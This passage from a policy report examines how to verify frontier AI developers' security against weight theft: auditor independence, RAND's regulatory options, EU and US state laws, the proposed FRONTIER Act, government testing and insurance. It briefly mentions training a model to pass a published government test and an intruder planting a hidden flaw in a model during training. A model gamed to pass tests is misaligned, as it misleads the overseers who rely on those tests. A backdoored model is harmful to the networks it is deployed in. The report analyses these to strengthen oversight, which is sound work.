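Repeat checks would be much easier to arrange for a few developers than for hundreds of factories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit firm makes $400,000 a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If the developer would drop the firm over a failing report, the firm could lose $2 million by reporting honestly. If a second team rechecks one audit in five and always spots a false pass, getting caught has to cost the firm more than $10 million for honesty to be the more profitable choice.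 If the second team rechecks every audit, getting caught only has to cost the firm more than $2 million.

Rechecking an audit would be harder in AI security than it was in Gujarat. The engineers there measured the same pollutants at the same spot with the same method, so a large gap in the readings pointed to a false report. Two honest security teams may find different flaws in the same network, and the network may have changed between their visits. An overseer could get a clearer answer by having a few trusted employees plant a flaw, such as an account that can approve its own transfers of a dummy model, and then seeing whether the auditors report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which whoever pays for the monitoring secretly changes something to see whether the monitor notices. The employees who know about the flaw would have to keep it from the auditors,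 which may be difficult if their employer badly wants to pass.

Random assignment would also need some adjustment. A security auditor takes months to learn a developer's systems, and every new firm that does so is another target for spies. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A developer could also help decide which firms are trustworthy enough to join the pool, as long as it couldn't then choose its auditor or dismiss the one assigned.

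Paying auditors from a common fund is probably the easiest part to copy, since developers can comfortably afford the fees. If all developers paid into the fund, no single one could use its fees as leverage. A consultancy might still go easy on a developer in the hope of selling it other services. American law already restricts what else financial auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

Outside verification would accomplish little unless a bad report had consequences. The Gujarat factories that cleaned up were those the regulator was likely to shut down. A government may hesitate to shut down one of a handful of AI companies, especially if it depends on that company's models or fears falling behind China. A developer that expects such hesitation is in the same position as the factories just over the pollution limit, which kept polluting much as before despite more honest audits.

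## Certification, regulation and government access

Anyone who oversees frontier developers needs either legal powers or something developers want enough to accept a check in return. Mitch and colleagues drew on lessons from other industries to design four options for AI security. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also been writing rules, most of which make developers describe their security without letting an outsider test it.

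### RAND's four options

Mandatory government standards are the strictest option. Congress would authorize a new AI Safety and Security Institute, built from an existing Commerce Department office, to regulate developers according to how much computation they use in training. Developers that use more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train a model would be in the top tier. They would write a security plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours and submit a risk report every quarter. Inspectors would visit to check their practices against the plan, and hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would try to break in. Developers between 10^23 and 10^26 operations would have a yearly audit, and those below 10^23 would certify themselves. The basic rules would roughly match SL3, while the goals for the top tier would extend to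 SL4.

Only developers that want to sell to US government agencies would need authorisation for federal use. The developer would choose an accredited assessor to test its security, and an expanded FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services, would decide whether to grant authorisation. The required level would depend on the data: SL1 to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement data and SL5 for Secret and Top Secret material. Taken literally, the SL5 requirement would exclude every developer from the most sensitive work, because RAND considered that level out of reach in 2024.

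Under industry-led certification, a consortium of developers would write the standard, accredit auditors and list certified models in a public registry. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's findings. Enforcement would be difficult. The industry bodies for the electric grid and card payments depend on powers that governments authorised, and AI has no body with such powers. A consortium could publicise a member's failures, but the risk of publicity might discourage companies from joining.

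The last option is self-regulation with government help. Officials would help write standards, share classified intelligence about threats, vet developers' staff as they already vet transport workers, and lend NSA and CISA testers to developers that asked for them. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 leans towards this approach and proposes a centre for sharing information about threats.

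| Option | Who checks | What triggers a check | What follows a failure | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | Government inspectors and testers | Training computation, then a schedule and any incidents | Repair deadline, fines, suspension, public naming | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Accredited assessor; a federal office decides | Applying to serve agencies, renewal, major model updates | Repair plan, then loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
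| Industry-led certification | Accredited auditor; a committee decides | Joining, incidents, significant changes | Repair plan, then loss of certificate and public disclosure | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | The developer, or government testers it invites | The developer's own choice | Nothing automatic | Low | Low | Low |

The last three columns are RAND's judgements, not measurements. In its fuller comparison, RAND describes the burden of industry certification as moderate. RAND gives voluntary schemes a low security rating mainly because it expects strict rules to drive companies away, but it acknowledges that developers know their own systems and might choose measures that achieve more for the same effort.

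The mandatory option would also need penalties large enough to matter. RAND's sample fines start at $100,000 for late incident reports or gaps in documentation. They start at $10 million for systemic failures or wilful neglect, with perhaps another $5 million a day until the developer fixes the problem.

If the hypothetical developer from the economic example raises its security spending from $216 million to $532 million during a race, it spends an extra $316 million and gives up $948 million worth of its lead, while its expected loss from a breach falls by $633 million. It is therefore about $630 million better off with weak security, and a fine would have to exceed that amount to make stronger security worthwhile. RAND's heaviest sample fine would take four months to reach it. RAND also suggests capping fines at 2 percent of annual revenue, which would keep the fine below that amount unless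 the company's revenue exceeded about $32 billion. An order to halt training would probably be a better deterrent, because it would take away the time the developer saves through weak security.

### What European and state laws require

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct duty, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this group.

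The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code covers physical security and insiders, and its protections apply throughout a model's life. Signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one conclusively rules out the risk. They also have to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. That range of attackers is similar to the one at SL3, and it leaves much of the decision about how far to plan for foreign intelligence services to the companies. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance with the Act in another way.

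According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the code's main requirement for outside evaluation is that independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similarly safe to one that already complies or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The code also lists outside security reviews as one way to check a company's own defences, but a company can substitute another measure that achieves the same objective.

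Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by requesting information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. A request for information could cover security records, but access to a model would give officials little information about who could steal it.

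The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and sets no minimum level of security. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, far less than the $630 million in the invented example. Because developers are held to their own frameworks, the law also makes it safer for them to promise less.

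SB 53 gives no official the right to inspect a developer's systems. Developers have to describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to let one examine their security. The state's emergency services office receives incident reports and, usually every three months, a summary of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. Employees may be a better source of information. The law protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation or a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports.

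According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left it out.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that text and replaced it with a version that requires no audit. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

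The final version closely follows California's but is stricter in places. Developers have to describe "in detail" how they handle the security of unreleased weights. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator will keep a register of large developers and their owners and can demand further reports. The office has no explicit power to inspect a developer's defences, and the text lacks California's whistleblower protections.

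The Illinois legislature kept independent third-party audits in SB 315, which it passed in 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the audits as the main feature that distinguishes SB 315 from the California and New York laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add much of the verification that California and New York left out. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

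The bill defines a "large" developer as one that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would require such developers to publish a framework that covers the security of their nonpublic weights. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for that framework, unlike in California.

Each year an outside auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework. The auditor would have access to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, but the developer could require it to work on site and restrict note-taking. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result.

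"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, would also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't soften the findings first. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments and ask to see the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. The verification rules don't give officials a right to test the developer's defences themselves.

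The Commerce Department would still have to write the rules that largely determine how thoroughly security is tested. The bill requires the yearly auditor to have worked with experts in model safety, but those experts may have no experience testing whether a network can be broken into. A verifier could subcontract to a security firm. The verifier's main test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to establish than whether two people approve each request for access.

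Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, an arrangement that made pollution auditors lenient in Gujarat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes competition among specialist firms as a strength because it draws on their expertise and greater capacity. To deter leniency, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A congressional watchdog would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent.

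The bill weakens another safeguard by shielding licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. This may persuade more firms to become verifiers, but victims of a catastrophe could not sue a verifier that was merely careless.

| Law | Duty to have security | Duty to publish a description | Outside check of defences | Regulator's access |
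|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code (enforceable since August 2026) | Yes, at an "adequate" level | Limited; details go mainly to the Commission | Security reviews in the voluntary code, with alternatives | Information and models |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Only what the developer's framework promises | Yes | None | Incident reports and risk summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only what the framework promises | Yes, in detail | None | As in California, plus any further reports it demands |
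| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Yes | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Verifiers' unredacted reports and evidence |

California and New York require developers to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. By the time someone is hurt, the thief might have had the model for months. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that a theft had happened. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

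None of the three American texts covers algorithmic secrets. OpenAI could have kept its 2023 breach from regulators under any of them, because the hacker took no weights.

The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for most violations. At that rate, a fine would take about 21 months to cancel the $630 million gain in the invented example. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could act faster by suspending work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would initially last up to 45 days, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying it. Weak security might not count as an imminent catastrophic risk until a theft was already under way.

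### What government testers examine

The US government already tests some frontier models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

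By its own terms, the order authorises no mandatory licence or approval before release, but later events make the arrangement look less voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

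The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test. But when the rules are secret too, outsiders cannot judge what a developer proves by taking part.

One of the order's aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it doesn't direct anyone to examine how developers guard their weights. Its security measures are for government networks and for infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities. It does require safeguards against hackers and insiders for the models that developers share with the government, because that access could give thieves another way in.

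The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, writes guidance on AI security and evaluates models with their developers' agreement. The UK AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access to test models and their safeguards.

Some of this work is ordinary security testing. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over that computer and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The test made customers safer, but it didn't establish whether an intruder could reach the model's weights. Testing that would require attacking OpenAI's internal network.

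The government could probably start staging mock attacks on AI developers without a new law if the developers agreed. NSA and CISA teams already do this for defence contractors for free, according to Mitch and colleagues. The developer would have to reveal its weaknesses to an intelligence agency, which some companies may dislike and foreign customers may dislike more.

A permanent role would need to be clearly assigned to an agency or official. RAND's mandatory option would turn CAISI into the regulator. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June predecessor of the FRONTIER Act under which CAISI's director would have licensed the verifiers. The July bill assigns licensing to the new Under Secretary instead.

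### Government contracts and insurance

Even without regulating, a government can reward good security by requiring it of its suppliers. In the invented example, the developer would choose to spend $532 million on security only if the contracts brought it more than about $630 million in extra profit. Contracts with a large government might bring in that much, especially if banks and other cautious customers adopted the same requirement, but contracts with a smaller one probably couldn't.

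Current purchasing rules cover only part of a developer's business. Mitch and colleagues point out that federal agencies can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services. The cloud service must meet the government's standard, but the developer doesn't have to apply the full set of controls to the systems where it builds the model. An intruder who tampered with the model during training could therefore get a hidden flaw into a well-protected government network. RAND's authorisation scheme would extend the security requirements to the developer.

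OpenAI has proposed a blueprint for federal rules that includes a security condition for government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that this condition and the blueprint's third-party audits rely on methods that don't yet exist. This objection applies more to judging a model's most severe risks than to checking hardware keys and access logs, so a purchasing rule could start with the security controls that auditors already know how to test.

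Lower insurance premiums for safer companies would not create a similar incentive if managers already estimated the risk correctly. Suppose the invented developer insures its own $10 billion loss, and the insurer can see exactly how secure it is. The premium would be about $1.26 billion if the company spent $216 million on security and about $630 million if it spent $532 million. This saving equals the reduction in expected loss that the company was already counting, so its best choice stays the same. If managers had underestimated the risk, insurance would help because they could see their mistake from the premium.

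If an insurer couldn't judge security and charged every developer the same premium, insurance would weaken security, because a fully insured company would have little reason to protect itself. An insurer therefore needs verification as much as a regulator does.

Compulsory insurance for the harm to outsiders would have a larger effect. If the hypothetical developer had to insure the $90 billion of harm to others as well as its own loss, it would spend $900 million on security even in a race. But an insurer would be hard to find, because few could pay $90 billion on one claim. Victims might also struggle to prove that a particular stolen model caused their losses. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, so those policies do not cover some of the most serious thefts.

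The insurance system for American nuclear operators offers a partial solution. Each operator must buy insurance for its own plant, and if an accident costs more than that policy covers, all of them contribute up to a limit. A similar pool for AI would give every developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' security.

### Whether the rules would cost too much or come too late

For a frontier developer, the objection that rules are burdensome mostly concerns delay and staff time, not audit fees. Mitch and colleagues also worry that poorly chosen requirements could slow useful work. They suggest that regulators estimate the burden before adopting a rule, and that developers choose their own methods for meeting the harder goals.

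Smaller companies have better grounds for complaint. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told researchers that the security rules for defence contractors kept them out of the market because they had no security team to handle the work. Applying rules only to developers above a set threshold deals with most of this problem. Congressman Scott Franklin says the FRONTIER Act covers only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models (quoted in Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). RAND's mandatory option is broader and would require even developers in the lowest tier to register their models and meet basic standards.

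But thresholds based on revenue can miss companies that are attractive targets for theft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, mentions Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory worth $32 billion. If such a laboratory had no revenue, it would be exempt from the FRONTIER Act's audit however much it spent, because the "large" category requires both spending and revenue. A threshold based on spending or computation alone would close this gap.

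Thresholds based on computation become outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep improving at the pace of the decade to 2023, a developer two years from now could match today's 10^26-operation model with an eighth of the computation. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, so an equally dangerous model could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

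The bill's timetable supports the objection that rules come too slowly. Anthropic thinks AI that can automate research could arrive in early 2027. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first minimum requirements would be due by the end of June. Large developers would have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors. The largest would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one is licensed, so some might not do so until mid-2028 or later.

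A law could shorten the wait by phasing in its requirements. It could require developers to report stolen weights from the start, put basic controls in place within the six to twelve months that RAND allows for SL3, and undergo full audits once enough firms can conduct them. California's abandoned plan to start audits in 2030 shows the danger of waiting for enough auditors, because few firms will train specialists for audits that nobody has to buy. Small paid pilots would give auditors income and practice in the meantime.

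Developers also face overlapping rules. California and New York can each accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if it is at least as strict, though New York still requires copies of the reports. Governments could extend this approach to security audits, so that one inspection against a shared standard would meet the requirements of the EU, the US federal government and the states. This would save engineers' time, but developers would have reason to get their audits wherever inspectors were most lenient, so participating governments would need to recheck some of each other's work.

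The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic AI risks. In their summary, the sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would have one federal minimum to meet, but states could no longer set stricter rules if it proved too weak.

Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer with thresholds or timetables. The EU's duties apply to any company that offers a covered model there, and New York's apply to any large developer whose model operates in the state. Foreign companies that compete in those markets therefore face the same rules, but a Chinese developer that serves only customers in China does not.

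Unlike most regulation, security rules also protect a company's lead over foreign rivals. In the earlier hypothetical case, a theft cut an American developer's lead from twelve months to two. A six-week delay to improve security would, on average, save more of the lead than it used up if it reduced the chance of such a theft by more than about 14 percentage points. An SL3 standard might not achieve that reduction, because it isn't aimed at states. The national-security case for accepting delay is therefore stronger for rules that aim at SL4, although these would also slow developers more.
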